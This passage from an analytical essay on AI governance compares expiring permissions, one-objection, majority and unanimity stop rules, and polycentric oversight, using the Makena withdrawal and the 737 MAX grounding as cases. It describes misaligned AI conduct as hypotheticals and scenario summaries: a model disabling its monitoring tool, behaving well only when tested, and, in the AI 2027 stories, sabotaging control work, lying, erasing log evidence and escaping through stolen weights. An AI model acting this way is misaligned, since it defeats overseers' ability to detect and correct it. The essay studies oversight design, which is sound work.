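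Makena stayed on sale for more than three years after that. A committee of outside advisers split over whether to keep it on the market. The Pink Sheet's *Accelerated Approval* reports that almost another year passed before the FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawal in October 2020.

*Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations* (Witten, 2023) describes what happened next. The maker requested a hearing within nine days. The FDA took ten months to grant the request and another fourteen to hold the hearing, partly because of disputes over documents and other preparations. By October 2022, even the maker agreed that the second trial had not confirmed the benefit. The advisers agreed, 15 to 0, and voted 14 to 1 against leaving the drug on the market while someone designed and ran another trial. The final decision came more than five months later.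 Approval of Makena and eight generic versions ended on 6 April 2023, according to the FDA's official notice (FDA, 2023).

One adviser at the hearing thought the evidence was "back to square zero, where we were before anything was studied." Another abstained from the vote on effectiveness because nobody could say that the drug did *not* work. Before Makena's approval in 2011, that much uncertainty would have kept it off the market without anyone having to act, but ending the approval took a formal proposal, a three-day hearing and thirty months.

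The maker had a right to a hearing but never a veto. The advisers could only advise, and the commissioner and chief scientist decided together. The Makena case is therefore weak evidence about the effect of adding veto players. It does show that procedure alone can keep a default in place for years, even when the company and the regulator agree that the crucial test has failed.

There were also serious arguments for keeping Makena on the market. BioPharma Dive, an industry news site, describes it as the only treatment available for preventing early labour. Medical organisations and groups representing minority patients supported it, and some patients credited it with helping them. Its maker wanted to keep selling it to women at higher risk during further study, and argued that a new trial would be easier if the drug stayed on sale. But the FDA's drug centre estimated in slides for the hearing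 that getting evidence from another trial would probably take ten years or more. The committee's patient representative said that if she were invited to join a trial while the drug was on sale, she would find a way to get the drug. Keeping Makena on sale might have made it harder to find out whether the drug worked.

Congress changed the withdrawal procedure in December 2022, but the new rules did not apply to cases already under way, including Makena's. The old statute entitled companies to an informal hearing but specified little else about the process. Under the U.S. Code's *Expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases or conditions*, a company now gets notice, an explanation, a meeting with the commissioner or a delegate, and a written appeal, and the public can comment. The company can also ask for an advisory committee, but only if none has already considered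 the issue. The FDA must set the conditions of any required confirmatory study by the date of approval, and may require the study to be under way before then.

The first withdrawal under the new procedure was much faster. Tobolowsky and Butler (2024), in *FDA Flexes its New FDORA Muscles in Withdrawing an Accelerated Approval*, calculate that the cancer drug Pepaxto took about seven months from proposal to withdrawal, compared with thirty for Makena. But advisers had already voted against Pepaxto, and its US marketing had stopped in October 2021 (Targeted Oncology, *FDA revokes melphalan flufenamide approval citing efficacy safety concerns*), so there were no continuing sales to defend. The cancer drug Avastin had also taken only eleven months under the old rules, so Makena may have been unusually slow. The new law sets no deadlines for the withdrawal steps.

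More importantly, the reform did not change the default, so accelerated approval still lasts until the FDA ends it. Hilzenrath (2026) reports in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* that many studies the FDA ordered for products already on sale are behind schedule or overdue. A company that can keep selling its product in the meantime has little reason to finish its study quickly.

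### Permission that expires

The alternative is to give permission for a fixed period. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes sunset clauses under which AI systems' authority to make decisions would end unless renewed, and compares them to emergency powers that expire. If three bodies must consent to the renewal, any of them can end the permission by refusing, whereas under open-ended permission any of them could use the same veto to block a pause.

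If Makena's approval had lasted ten years, it would have expired in February 2021. The FDA might have renewed it, given how divided its advisers had been. But if it had not, the drug would have been off the market during the long wait for a hearing, and its maker would have had a strong reason to speed up the process.

Waiting for a permission to expire is a poor way to respond to an emergency. If a warning is equally likely to come at any time during a one-year permission, the average wait until renewal is six months. Three-month permissions would cut that to about six weeks but require four times as many reviews. Someone would still need the power to order an immediate stop in response to urgent warnings.

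When Congress was considering laws that would require government programmes to be reauthorised at least every five years, Romer and Rosenthal warned that the laws could strengthen the agencies they were meant to control, because legislators unwilling to lose a programme might accept an inflated budget to save it. An AI company could apply the same pressure by offering a weak safety plan just before its permission expired.

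The table shows the level of restriction the company and the regulator would end up with if the company wants 20 and the regulator wants 70.

| If there is no renewal | Company writes the terms | Regulator writes the terms |
|---|---|---|
| The model continues at 20 | 20 | 20 |
| The model shuts down completely, at 100 | 40 | 70 |
| The model continues for essential users only, at 80 | 60 | 70 |

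Expiry helps the regulator in both cases. But if the company writes the terms, the regulator does worse when the fallback is a complete shutdown than when it is a partial one, because it will accept a worse plan to avoid a complete shutdown. The Oregon safety net illustrates the same point. The fallback can also be too mild. If the model would continue at 30 without a renewal, the company would refuse anything stricter and the regulator would refuse anything looser, so the model would stay at 30.

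A regulator would also do better if it could renew some uses and refuse others. Tsebelis notes that American presidents keep asking for a similar power, the line-item veto, because without it they must accept or reject a whole bill. The FDA can already do this. In September 2026 it withdrew approval for one use of the lung cancer drug Zepzelca after a failed trial but left another in place, as Attobrah (2026) reports in *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*.

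One objection to expiry is that useful models will be shut down because of missed paperwork. Suppose that three bodies must renew a permission every three months, and that each has a 5 percent chance of missing a deadline because of a vacancy or a backlog. A harmless model then has only a 54 percent chance of lasting a year without a lapse. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues warn that AI governance can produce a growing number of committees whose decisions stall, and under an expiry rule a stalled committee would shut down a model. An automatic two-week extension would prevent many of these accidents, but it would have to be limited to one, because repeated extensions would restore the original default.

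Even a deliberate lapse can hurt people who depend on the model. The FDA faced this problem when it withdrew Makena, and it refused the maker's request for a delay. It acknowledged that some of the drug was already in circulation and told patients with questions to speak to their healthcare providers. A model that runs on its developer's computers leaves no leftover stock, so the tax office could lose access overnight. A known expiry date at least gives the office time to arrange a backup, which a sudden shutdown order does not. Limited service for essential users would help more and, as the table shows, need not weaken the regulator.

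A harder problem is that renewal may become routine. If the fallback is a complete shutdown, any regulator whose ideal point is below 60 would rather renew on the old terms, at 20, than let the permission lapse. As more people come to depend on the model, a regulator that once wanted 70 might slip to 55 and start approving whatever the company sends. Romer and Rosenthal expected something similar from congressional committees that were swamped with reviews. A partial shutdown at 80 makes refusal easier, since a regulator at 55 would prefer it to renewal at 20. Requiring fresh test results for each renewal would also help, because an overdue study would put the permission at risk. But an expiry date can't stop a regulator who dreads a lapse from waiving that requirement.

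The remaining objection is that rivals may not face an expiry rule. If a model lapses and its users move to a competitor with weaker safeguards, they may be worse off than before. Makena's maker argued similarly, warning that patients would turn to copies from compounding pharmacies, which mix drugs themselves and do not have to follow the usual manufacturing standards. The maker had also offered to withdraw Makena voluntarily later. The Pink Sheet's *Makena* reports that the FDA's drug centre preferred a formal order, partly because it would remove the generic versions at the same time. An expiry rule for AI would likewise have to cover every comparable model on sale in the country. It would still not reach foreign competitors that sell elsewhere, or models whose weights people have already downloaded.

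## Stop rules: one objection, a majority or everyone

When a warning is too urgent to wait for a permission to expire, somebody has to halt the model. Where several bodies share authority over it, a stop rule sets whether one, a majority or all of them must agree to halt it. Requiring more agreement makes them less likely to halt a harmless model but more likely to let a dangerous one run.

### Five reviewers

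Suppose five bodies examine the logs from the model that disabled its monitoring tool: the company's board, an outside testing laboratory, the national regulator, the allied government and the company's cloud provider. If the model is dangerous, each has an 80 percent chance of recognising this and objecting. If it is harmless, each has a 5 percent chance of objecting by mistake. Assume for now that their mistakes are unrelated.

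If all five must agree to a stop, the chance that they halt a dangerous model is 0.8⁵, or 33 percent. The chance that they halt a safe one is about one in three million, because all five would have to make the same mistake.

If any one of the five can order a stop, the model keeps running only when nobody objects. For a dangerous model, the chance of that is 0.2⁵, or 0.03 percent, so they halt it 99.97 percent of the time. For a harmless model, the chance is 0.95⁵, or 77 percent, so they halt it by mistake 23 percent of the time.

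Under majority rule, a stop requires at least three of the five bodies to object. There are ten ways to pick three bodies out of five, so the chance that exactly three object to a dangerous model is 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2², or 20 percent. The chance that four object is 41 percent, and the chance that all five object is 33 percent, so the total chance of a stop is 94 percent. For a harmless model, the same calculation gives 0.1 percent.

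The last column of the table assumes that the five review 1,000 models, of which 100 are dangerous.

| Objections needed | Chance of halting a dangerous model | Chance of halting a harmless model | Models halted out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.97% | 23% | 100 dangerous, 204 harmless |
| 2 | 99.3% | 2.3% | 99 dangerous, 20 harmless |
| 3 | 94% | 0.1% | 94 dangerous, 1 harmless |
| 4 | 74% | 0.003% | 74 dangerous, none harmless |
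| 5 | 33% | 0.00003% | 33 dangerous, none harmless |

A majority of the five bodies makes both kinds of mistake less often than any one body would alone. Under the one-objection rule, two-thirds of the models they halt are harmless, even though each body rarely raises a false alarm.

The best rule depends on how much worse it is to miss a danger than to halt a harmless model. Moving from two objections to one catches 0.64 more dangerous models per 1,000 and halts 183 more harmless ones, which is worthwhile only if missing a danger is more than about 286 times as bad as a needless stop. For moving from three objections to two, the threshold is about four times. In the earlier example, a hidden goal would cost the company five times as much as a halt after general release, so a company minimising its own losses would require two objections, though somebody who also counted the harm to outsiders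 might well require only one.

Repeated reviews make false alarms more likely. If the five bodies reviewed a harmless model every three months, the one-objection rule would have a 64 percent chance of halting it at least once in a year. Repetition would also help a unanimity rule, raising the chance of halting a dangerous model from 33 percent to 80 percent, but the halt might come a year late. The 80 percent figure also assumes that each review is independent, although the same people would probably repeat many of their earlier mistakes.

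Sah and Stiglitz (1986) study the general form of this trade-off in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*. People sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones, and the paper examines how an organisation's structure combines those mistakes. In a hierarchy, a project must get past every level. In a polyarchy, several units can each accept a project alone, so one that fails with the first unit may succeed with the next. A hierarchy therefore accepts fewer bad projects than a polyarchy but also rejects more good ones. If the "project" is halting a model, a rule that requires everyone to agree to the halt works like a hierarchy, and a rule that lets one objection halt the model works like a polyarchy.

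In *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) added committees and worked out how many members should have to agree. They also included the cost of each evaluation, which the table leaves out. Every extra reviewer of a frontier model needs access, staff and time, and the model may be doing damage during the review.

More reviewers can reduce both kinds of mistake. If halting a model required objections from six of eleven similar bodies, they would halt 98.8 percent of dangerous models and fewer than one in 100,000 harmless ones. The Moore-Shannon theorem in engineering is an extreme version of this result, in which enough unreliable components can make a completely reliable system. But Sah (1991) points out in *Fallibility in Human Organizations* that complete reliability takes an infinite number of components, at infinite cost. With AI the limit comes much sooner,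 because few organisations can examine a frontier model properly, and those that can may rely on the same evidence.

### Shared evidence and shared pressure

Suppose the five bodies all rely on one test report half the time and judge independently the rest of the time. When they rely on the same report, they all reach the same verdict, which is as accurate as one body's judgment. The table gives the chance of halting a dangerous model, then the chance of halting a harmless one.

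| Stop rule | Always independent | Same verdict half the time | Always the same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 99.97%, 23% | 90%, 14% | 80%, 5% |
| Three of five | 94%, 0.1% | 87%, 2.6% | 80%, 5% |
| All five | 33%, almost 0% | 56%, 2.5% | 80%, 5% |

Sharing evidence narrows the gap between the rules, as it did with the three bodies in the earlier example. Majority rule also loses much of its protection against false alarms, because one misleading report can now persuade three bodies at once.

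A misaligned model could cause this problem by behaving well whenever it recognises a test. Every body that relies on the test will then think the model harmless and will object only by mistake. It would help if one body studied the training records, another ran its own tests and a third interviewed the engineers. They should also write down their verdicts before discussing them. Discussion lets each body learn what the others found, but it can also spread one confident person's mistake to everyone.

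Shared incentives can have the same effect even when the evidence is good. Suppose all five bodies depend on the company's revenue and will not object without proof, which the logs do not provide. The model then keeps running under every rule. Replacing one of the five with a body that doesn't need the money raises the chance of halting a dangerous model from zero to 80 percent under the one-objection rule, with only a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. Under majority rule, the chance of halting it stays at zero because the new body can't get two others to agree. Adding an independent member to a compliant committee may therefore achieve nothing unless that member can stop the model alone.

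Pressure can also make bodies too cautious. A regulator who takes the blame for disasters but gets no credit for useful models may object whenever anything looks odd. If each of the five bodies had a 95 percent chance of objecting to a dangerous model and a 30 percent chance of objecting to a harmless one, the one-objection rule would halt 83 percent of harmless models. Requiring four objections would reduce that to 3 percent and still halt 98 percent of dangerous ones. So a rule that suits complacent reviewers can be a bad one for nervous ones, and nobody is likely to know these percentages in advance.

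### The unilateralist's curse

The one-objection rule can cause false alarms even when nobody is selfish or careless. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group in which each person can take an action that affects all the others. If each relies on their own judgment, somebody will act more often than is best, even if everyone cares only about the common good. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, introduces the problem by comparing it to the winner's curse in auctions. The winner of an auction may have paid too much, since every other bidder thought the item was worth less. Similarly, the first person to act alone is likely to be the one who most overestimates the benefits.

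The curse applies to two kinds of AI decision, with opposite results.

When any single developer can release a model, the most optimistic developer in effect decides for everyone. Suppose five developers can each build a model with the same dangerous ability, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of recognising the danger. The chance that at least one of them misses it and releases the model is 67 percent.

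The other kind of rule lets any single body order a stop, so the most worried body decides for everyone. Requiring every body's consent before release works the same way, because any one body can refuse. If all five bodies must consent, they will block 23 percent of harmless models.

The unilateralist's curse does not apply to a majority vote, because nobody can act alone. It also does not apply to a stop that needs everyone's agreement, where the usual mistake is stopping too rarely. A developer that pauses its own work is a different case too, because it does not impose the pause on its rivals.

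A mistaken release is a more serious form of the curse than a mistaken stop, because nobody can recall every copy of a model once a developer has published its weights. If one body mistakenly stops a model that runs on the company's own computers, the stop can end as soon as the other bodies prove that the model is safe. The stop may still do harm, particularly if the tax office has no backup, but it leaves time to correct the mistake. That is a good reason to let one body stop a model even where no single developer should be free to release one.

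Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" to discourage people from acting alone, and the example of the five reviewers shows why it might help. Suppose again that one model in ten is dangerous. A regulator who finds the logs alarming should put the chance that this model is dangerous at 64 percent. If the regulator then learns that the other four examined the same logs independently and saw no danger, the chance falls to about 0.3 percent. If the others have not looked yet, the chance is still 64 percent, so the regulator needs to find out whether they have reviewed the logs before deferring to them.

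*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* accepts the mathematics of the curse but argues that the result depends on people failing to consider what must be true for their own decision to matter. It applies a 1998 analysis of this reasoning by Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer. Under a one-objection rule, an objection matters only if nobody else objects, which is itself some evidence that the model is harmless. A body that understands this will object less often. It can't always hold back, though, because if all five did so, their silence would no longer be evidence that the model is harmless.

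Suppose missing a danger is ten times as bad as a needless stop, and the bodies cannot talk to one another. If all five reason in this way, each will object about two-thirds of the time when it finds the logs alarming. The chance of halting a harmless model then falls from 23 percent to 15 percent, and the chance of halting a dangerous one falls to 98 percent. Strategic reasoning therefore weakens the curse but does not remove it. Requiring two objections would do better, halting a harmless model 2.3 percent of the time and a dangerous one 99.3 percent of the time.

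*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects more broadly that societies often benefit from people who act without permission, and points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support conformity. An engineer who reports a danger that managers have dismissed is also acting alone. A rule that made such people wait for a majority could suppress the warning that the majority needs to change its mind. The case for conformity is stronger for halting a model than for telling others about a problem.

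### The launch poll

Rocket launches use a one-objection rule. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) describe how every station reports in turn whether it is ready, and one "no-go" holds the launch without the objector having to persuade the others.

This rule makes sense partly because a rocket stays on the launch pad by default. It can usually fly another day if someone isn't ready, but nobody can bring it back to the pad intact after launch. Releasing a model's weights is similar, so the launch poll is a better guide to release than to withdrawing a model that millions of people already use.

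The stations also watch different things. Suppose a fault affects one of five systems, and only the station watching that system can detect it, which it does 80 percent of the time. The other four each have their usual 5 percent chance of objecting by mistake. The one-objection rule holds the launch 84 percent of the time, but majority rule does so only 1 percent of the time, because the other stations almost always outvote the one that detected the fault.

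The five AI reviewers in the earlier calculation were answering the same question from the same logs, so a lack of agreement was a reason for doubt. In practice, reviewers may know different things. A security team may see that a model has tampered with its monitor while a biology team finds nothing wrong, and the biology team's approval is not evidence about the monitor. One objection should be enough when each body watches for a danger the others cannot see, but it is safer to require two or three when they are all interpreting the same evidence.

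People also have to be willing to object. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite Toyota's andon cord, which any worker can pull to stop the factory without being punished. Suppose fear of blame halved each reviewer's chance of objecting to a dangerous model, from 80 percent to 40 percent. If reviewers still judged independently, the one-objection rule would halt 92 percent of dangerous models, majority rule 32 percent and unanimity only 1 percent. Intimidation weakens the two rules that need more agreement far more than it weakens the one-objection rule. For this reason, Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest keeping an objector's name out of the public record while publishing the name of whoever made the decision.

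They also argue that a stop authority nobody has used or tested is only a claim. A practice run would show whether the night-shift engineer knows whom to call, or whether a halt also disables the tools needed to investigate it, but not whether that engineer would order a halt that cost the company $20 million a week.

One way to combine the rules is to let any body halt a model for 48 hours but require a second body's agreement to extend the halt. On the original figures, the five bodies would halt 99.97 percent of dangerous models at first and keep 99.3 percent of all dangerous models off after 48 hours. They would also halt 23 percent of harmless models, but only 2.3 percent of all harmless models would stay off for more than 48 hours. This works only if the model restarts by default when no second body supports the objection. If a restart needed everyone's consent, a single objector could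 keep the model off indefinitely. The rule would also have to require new evidence before a body could order a second halt, because otherwise that body could evade the limit by ordering one every two days.

### Ten votes on Agent-4

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional committee facing such a decision. In the scenario, an American company called OpenBrain uses a model called Agent-4 to do most of its research. The company's safety team finds circumstantial evidence that Agent-4 is sabotaging work meant to keep it under control. With a Chinese rival only two months behind, the company's leaders hesitate. A whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*, and under public pressure the government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders.

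Worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a slowdown would sacrifice the American lead. The chief executive proposes a compromise of extra safety training and closer monitoring, which would let work continue at almost full speed. The committee votes 6–4 "to slow down and reassess" in the story's slowdown ending, and 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 inside the company in its race ending.

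The outcome under other stop rules follows directly, if nobody's vote changes with the rule.

| Votes needed to slow down | Slowdown ending (6 of 10 in favour) | Race ending (4 of 10 in favour) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Slow down | Slow down |
| 6, a majority | Slow down | Continue |
| 7, a two-thirds majority | Continue | Continue |
| 10 | Continue | Continue |

The two endings differ by only two members' votes, and that difference changes the outcome only under rules close to a simple majority. If one vote were enough to slow down, the committee would do so in both endings, and if seven or ten were needed, it would do so in neither. If one member changed sides in the slowdown ending, the vote would be 5–5 and the outcome would depend on the default. The motion to slow down would fail, so Agent-4 would keep working. If the vote had been on renewing Agent-4's permission, the same tie would have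 stopped it.

Ten independent reviewers would rarely split so evenly. With the earlier error rates, about eight would object to a dangerous model, and usually one or none would object to a harmless one. If the members were independent, even the four votes for slowing down in the race ending would raise the chance of danger from 10 percent to 39 percent. But the fictional members all heard the same briefing, so their votes were not independent, and they were weighing the race with China as well as the evidence about Agent-4.

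The faction that wants to keep racing is still strong after the vote, so the committee first cuts off the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to communicate, rather than shutting the model down. Researchers then question isolated copies about their earlier work and catch them telling contradictory lies. Only this evidence leads to a shutdown. A small majority may therefore be enough for a cautious first step that helps people find out whether a bigger one is necessary.

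Later in the same ending, the committee, which has grown to between ten and twenty members, adopts a stricter rule. The full committee must now approve any change to the document that sets out the goals and principles its AI should follow. This makes it harder for a few people to give the AI secret loyalties. If it means every member must sign, it also makes good changes harder. If each of twenty members is 95 percent likely to approve a sensible correction, all of them would approve it only 36 percent of the time.

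Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, but they wrote both endings from the same starting point and chose both tallies, so the story is not evidence about how a real committee would vote. They were trying to predict events and recommend neither ending as a plan, though they think slowing down was the better choice. The story is more useful for finding steps that the error rates leave out. The committee needed a leak before it had anything to vote on and a way to investigate after the vote.

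*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes a shutdown without a committee vote. The US Department of Energy oversees tests in which Agent-4 and a rival company's model examine each other. The results are ambiguous because Agent-4 has already removed the most damaging evidence from its logs. Several bodies pool their assessments, and the White House concludes that Agent-4 is more likely than not misaligned. The president then orders OpenBrain to terminate every running copy.

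The order is decisive but comes too late, because Agent-4 has already let Chinese hackers steal its weights. It later spreads copies around the world. The shutdown succeeded in the earlier story, but the later scenario deliberately changes how Agent-4 behaves and gives OpenBrain stronger competitors, so the different outcomes do not show that committees are better than presidents. They do show that, under every stop rule in the tables above, a vote to halt the model has to come while the voters still control all the copies.

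AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040*, applies a stop rule to whole countries. It appeared in July 2026, and Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo and Larsen were among its six authors. Unlike the earlier scenarios, it is a recommendation. In it, the United States and China agree to inspect each other's data centres and to develop AI slowly enough to keep it safe. Governments ban a training practice everywhere if a majority of nations, "weighted by bargaining clout," consider it unsafe.

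In practice, this majority rule seems to require agreement between the two strongest countries. In an episode set in 2031, American regulators want to ban a new method that lets models keep learning while in use, but Chinese regulators think it is safe. The two presidents bargain and threaten each other until Xi Jinping accepts a ban that also binds the United States. *Introducing Plan A (2026)*, by a co-author of *AI 2027*, describes the other countries as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers." If both governments must agree and each independently recognises a real danger 80 percent of the time, they will ban a dangerous practice only 64 percent of the time, even before either considers the ban's disadvantages for itself.

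The critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that this is hardly a decision procedure. Agreements normally limit how far the parties can rely on their strength, and governments would want to know before signing how they would settle disputes. One of the scenario's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to include, and that even a loose arrangement with open research would be better than the present situation. Under the plan, either government could act alone by destroying the other's computing power, if it were willing to lose its own. That loss might reasonably make a government hesitate to stop a dangerous project this way, even after a strong warning.

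## Polycentric governance: several centres that can each act

A government can also act alone more gently, by banning a product on its own territory and leaving other governments to decide for themselves. A system like this is polycentric if the authorities are partly independent but make and enforce their decisions under shared rules.

The idea of polycentric governance comes from a dispute about American cities. A typical metropolitan area had many overlapping cities, counties and special districts, and reformers wanted to merge them into one government. In 1961, Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren replied in *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas* that a single government might suit a harbour or an airport but could take two or three years to improve a pavement. They called the existing arrangement polycentric because it had many formally independent centres of decision-making.

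Independent centres form a system only if they take account of each other, for instance by competing, signing contracts or taking their disputes to court, and only research can show whether they do. McGinnis (2016), in *Polycentric Governance in Theory and Practice*, counts companies and professional associations as centres alongside governments, so the board of an AI company could be one.

### Acting alone and acting together

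A reluctant member of a polycentric system holds back only the part it controls, whereas everyone in a chain of vetoes can go only as far as the most reluctant member allows.

Suppose five countries each account for a fifth of a model's use. After a misalignment warning, their regulators take 1, 2, 2, 3 and 10 days to decide that the model should stop.

| Arrangement | Average time the model stays in use |
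|---|---|
| Any one regulator can halt it everywhere | 1 day |
| A majority can halt it everywhere | 2 days |
| Each regulator can halt it in its own country | 3.6 days |
| All five must agree before it stops anywhere | 10 days |

Separate bans are slower here than a majority vote, but a majority vote needs an institution that can enforce its decisions in all five countries. Separate bans also limit the damage from false alarms, which are the main weakness of letting one body stop a model everywhere. If one regulator mistakenly bans a harmless model, four-fifths of the users can still use it.

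The same bodies can be independent centres for one decision and veto players for another. In southern California, as Ostrom and colleagues describe, each water supplier could pump from a shared underground basin without asking its neighbours, and the state courts settled the resulting disputes. But lawsuits did not increase the water supply. Bringing more water from the Colorado River took a joint project that every agency had to ratify. Similarly, a country can ban a model on its own, but a treaty to pause all frontier training would make each signatory a veto player.

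### What Elinor Ostrom found

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist whose husband Vincent co-wrote the 1961 article, spent decades testing the idea. Her *Beyond Markets and States* (2010) reports that her teams never found a large, centralised police department that outperformed smaller ones serving similar neighbourhoods. In a study of 80 metropolitan areas, however, the most efficient areas had many forces on patrol but only a few organisations running crime laboratories and radio communications. By analogy, countries might share a few laboratories for testing AI models while each keeps its own power to ban those models.

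She also studied forests, fisheries and irrigation systems, which users can ruin by taking too much. No particular rule worked everywhere, but the systems that lasted had several things in common:

- The users could make their own rules, and the government recognised their right to do so.
- People accountable to the users monitored what everyone took.
- Penalties started low and rose for repeat offenders.
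- Users had a quick, cheap way to settle disputes.
- Where a resource was part of something larger, local bodies worked within wider ones.

A later review covered more than 100 studies of these principles, and two-thirds of the studies supported them.

Laboratory experiments suggest why talking and monitoring help. Eight people could each put tokens into a shared fund that paid less per token as the total grew. The group would have earned the most by investing 36 tokens in total. Theory predicted that self-interest would push the total to 64, and people who could not communicate invested even more. Groups that talked and chose their own system of fines earned 90 percent of the best possible return. In Colombian villages, people who talked face to face showed more restraint than people under an imposed limit with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection.

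AI companies might likewise respect limits they helped write more than a rule nobody enforced. But these studies are about restraint among people who deal with each other repeatedly, and they provide little evidence about how fast a group can stop something dangerous.

In *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change*, Elinor Ostrom (2009) argued that cities, regions and countries should cut emissions without waiting for a worldwide agreement, partly because they would learn from each other's attempts. She did not think local action would be enough, because polluters could move elsewhere and some governments would leave the work to others.

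### Grounding the Boeing 737 MAX

Civil aviation offers a real-world test of polycentric governance. In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people. A second crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157. In both cases, software had repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. Each country's regulator could ban the aircraft from its own airspace.

| Date | Decision |
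|---|---|
| 10 March 2019 | Ethiopian Airlines grounds its own MAX aircraft after the crash. |
| 11 March | China becomes the first country to order a grounding. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) declares the aircraft airworthy. |
| 12 March | Singapore, India, Turkey, South Korea, the European Union and others ban it. |
| 13 March | The FAA grounds it, after 51 other regulators. |
| 18 November 2020 | The FAA lifts its order. |
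| January 2021 | Canada and the European Union approve the aircraft's return. |
| August 2021 | India approves its return. |
| December 2021 | China approves the modified design, though its airlines do not resume passenger flights until January 2023. |

If all 52 regulators had needed to agree, the MAX would have kept flying everywhere until at least 13 March. Boeing would have needed to persuade only one government to keep it flying, and its chief executive had assured President Trump that the aircraft was safe. The regulators were just as independent when the aircraft returned, so China could keep it out of Chinese airspace for another year but could not stop America from letting it fly there.

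The four months between the crashes are less encouraging, because any regulator could have grounded the MAX and none did. Not all of them had the relevant information. In December 2018, an unpublished FAA analysis estimated that the flaw could cause as many as 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody corrected it. Brazil's regulator had mentioned the software in a report before the first crash, but a matching table in Canada's report left it out.

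Regulators can act sooner if they share information. Suppose a model disables a monitoring tool about once a month in each of five countries, and every regulator wants to see five cases before acting. Each would need about five months working separately, but only about one month if they pooled their reports.

### Why a model is harder to ground

An aircraft is in one place at a time, and a regulator can see whether it has landed. A frontier model, by contrast, may run in one country and serve users in a hundred. A foreign regulator can block access for its own residents, but it cannot switch off the computers or stop the company's engineers from using the model internally. If the home regulator is late, as the FAA was, the model keeps running until that regulator acts.

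Users may also get around a ban. Ostrom described a version of this problem, called leakage, in climate policy. In the five-country example, suppose half of the users who lost access could still reach the model through the slowest country to act. Average use would then last 6.8 days instead of 3.6. If a single running copy could attack computers anywhere, the danger would last the full ten days.

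Foreign bans can still make the company more likely to halt the model everywhere. In the earlier example, a five-week halt after general release would cost $100 million, and the board would order one only if it saw more than a 20 percent chance of a hidden goal. Suppose countries providing 60 percent of the revenue ban the model for those five weeks. Halting it everywhere else would then cost only another $40 million, and the board's threshold would fall to 8 percent. A board that saw a 10 percent chance would now halt the model everywhere, although no foreign regulator could order it to.

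That pressure does not work once a company has published a model's weights, because people can run their own copies. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that anyone with the weights can remove a model's safeguards, often with little computing power, and that developers often cannot monitor how people use the model. A regulator could still ban businesses from using the model, but it would have to find the copies one by one.

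### Capture and abuse of power

One argument for dispersed authority is that a regulator may come to serve the company it oversees, which political scientists call capture. The FAA let Boeing employees carry out some inspections on its behalf, and later fined the company for putting undue pressure on them. This does not prove that capture caused the delay in March 2019, since the FAA said at the time that it lacked the data to act. But regulators elsewhere could ground the aircraft without first settling whether the FAA had been captured. McGinnis argues more generally that if a narrow group controls one part of a polycentric system, people elsewhere can use their own powers against that group.

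Several centres also protect against honest mistakes. In the late 1980s, cod fishers in Newfoundland warned that the stock was about to collapse. The Canadian government trusted its own scientific model, which was wrong, and the stock collapsed in 1992. The fishers had no authority to close the fishery themselves.

Ball would disperse authority by having the government license several private bodies to certify AI developers. Joining would be voluntary and would give developers protection from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Developers might pick the most lenient body, so Ball includes safeguards against this. Lax checking has been a serious problem with carbon credits. Ostrom cites a study of 93 randomly chosen projects in which most of the consultants hired to check them lacked the necessary knowledge and spent only a few hours on each case.

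Concentrated power over AI could also threaten democracy. An official who could shut down every frontier model could cut off political opponents while leaving the government's own models running. A small group that controlled the most capable models might attempt a coup. A coup normally requires the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse. Models that could do their work and obeyed only the group would remove the need for their cooperation.

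Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues draw on federalism and the separation of powers to argue for checks among the public, the state, companies and AI systems, which they treat as a fourth kind of actor. Their case is conceptual, and they limit it to liberal democracies with market economies. Such checks would depend on access, because a court or a rival agency cannot stop secret misuse of a model that only a few people may inspect. Each additional body with the power to stop AI systems could also abuse that power, for example by threatening to cut off a hospital, which is a reason to limit how much any one body can switch off.

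### Gaps, blame and sudden shocks

When authority is dispersed, some dangers can end up being nobody's responsibility. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, finds that AI companies' safety policies treat each type of hazard separately and concentrate on prevention. The policies have no clear plan for a model that copies itself out of the company but fails to improve itself, which leaves nobody sure how dangerous it is. The company might expect the cloud provider to find the copies, while the cloud provider waits for the police.

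Even when several bodies could act, each may wait for another. Ostrom and colleagues saw this in air pollution, where a town that imposed controls put its businesses at a disadvantage, so each town excused its inaction by pointing to its neighbours. McGinnis warns that citizens may then struggle to work out which official to blame. Competition can also loosen existing rules. Mengesha notes that Anthropic's approach allows it to lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without those safeguards.

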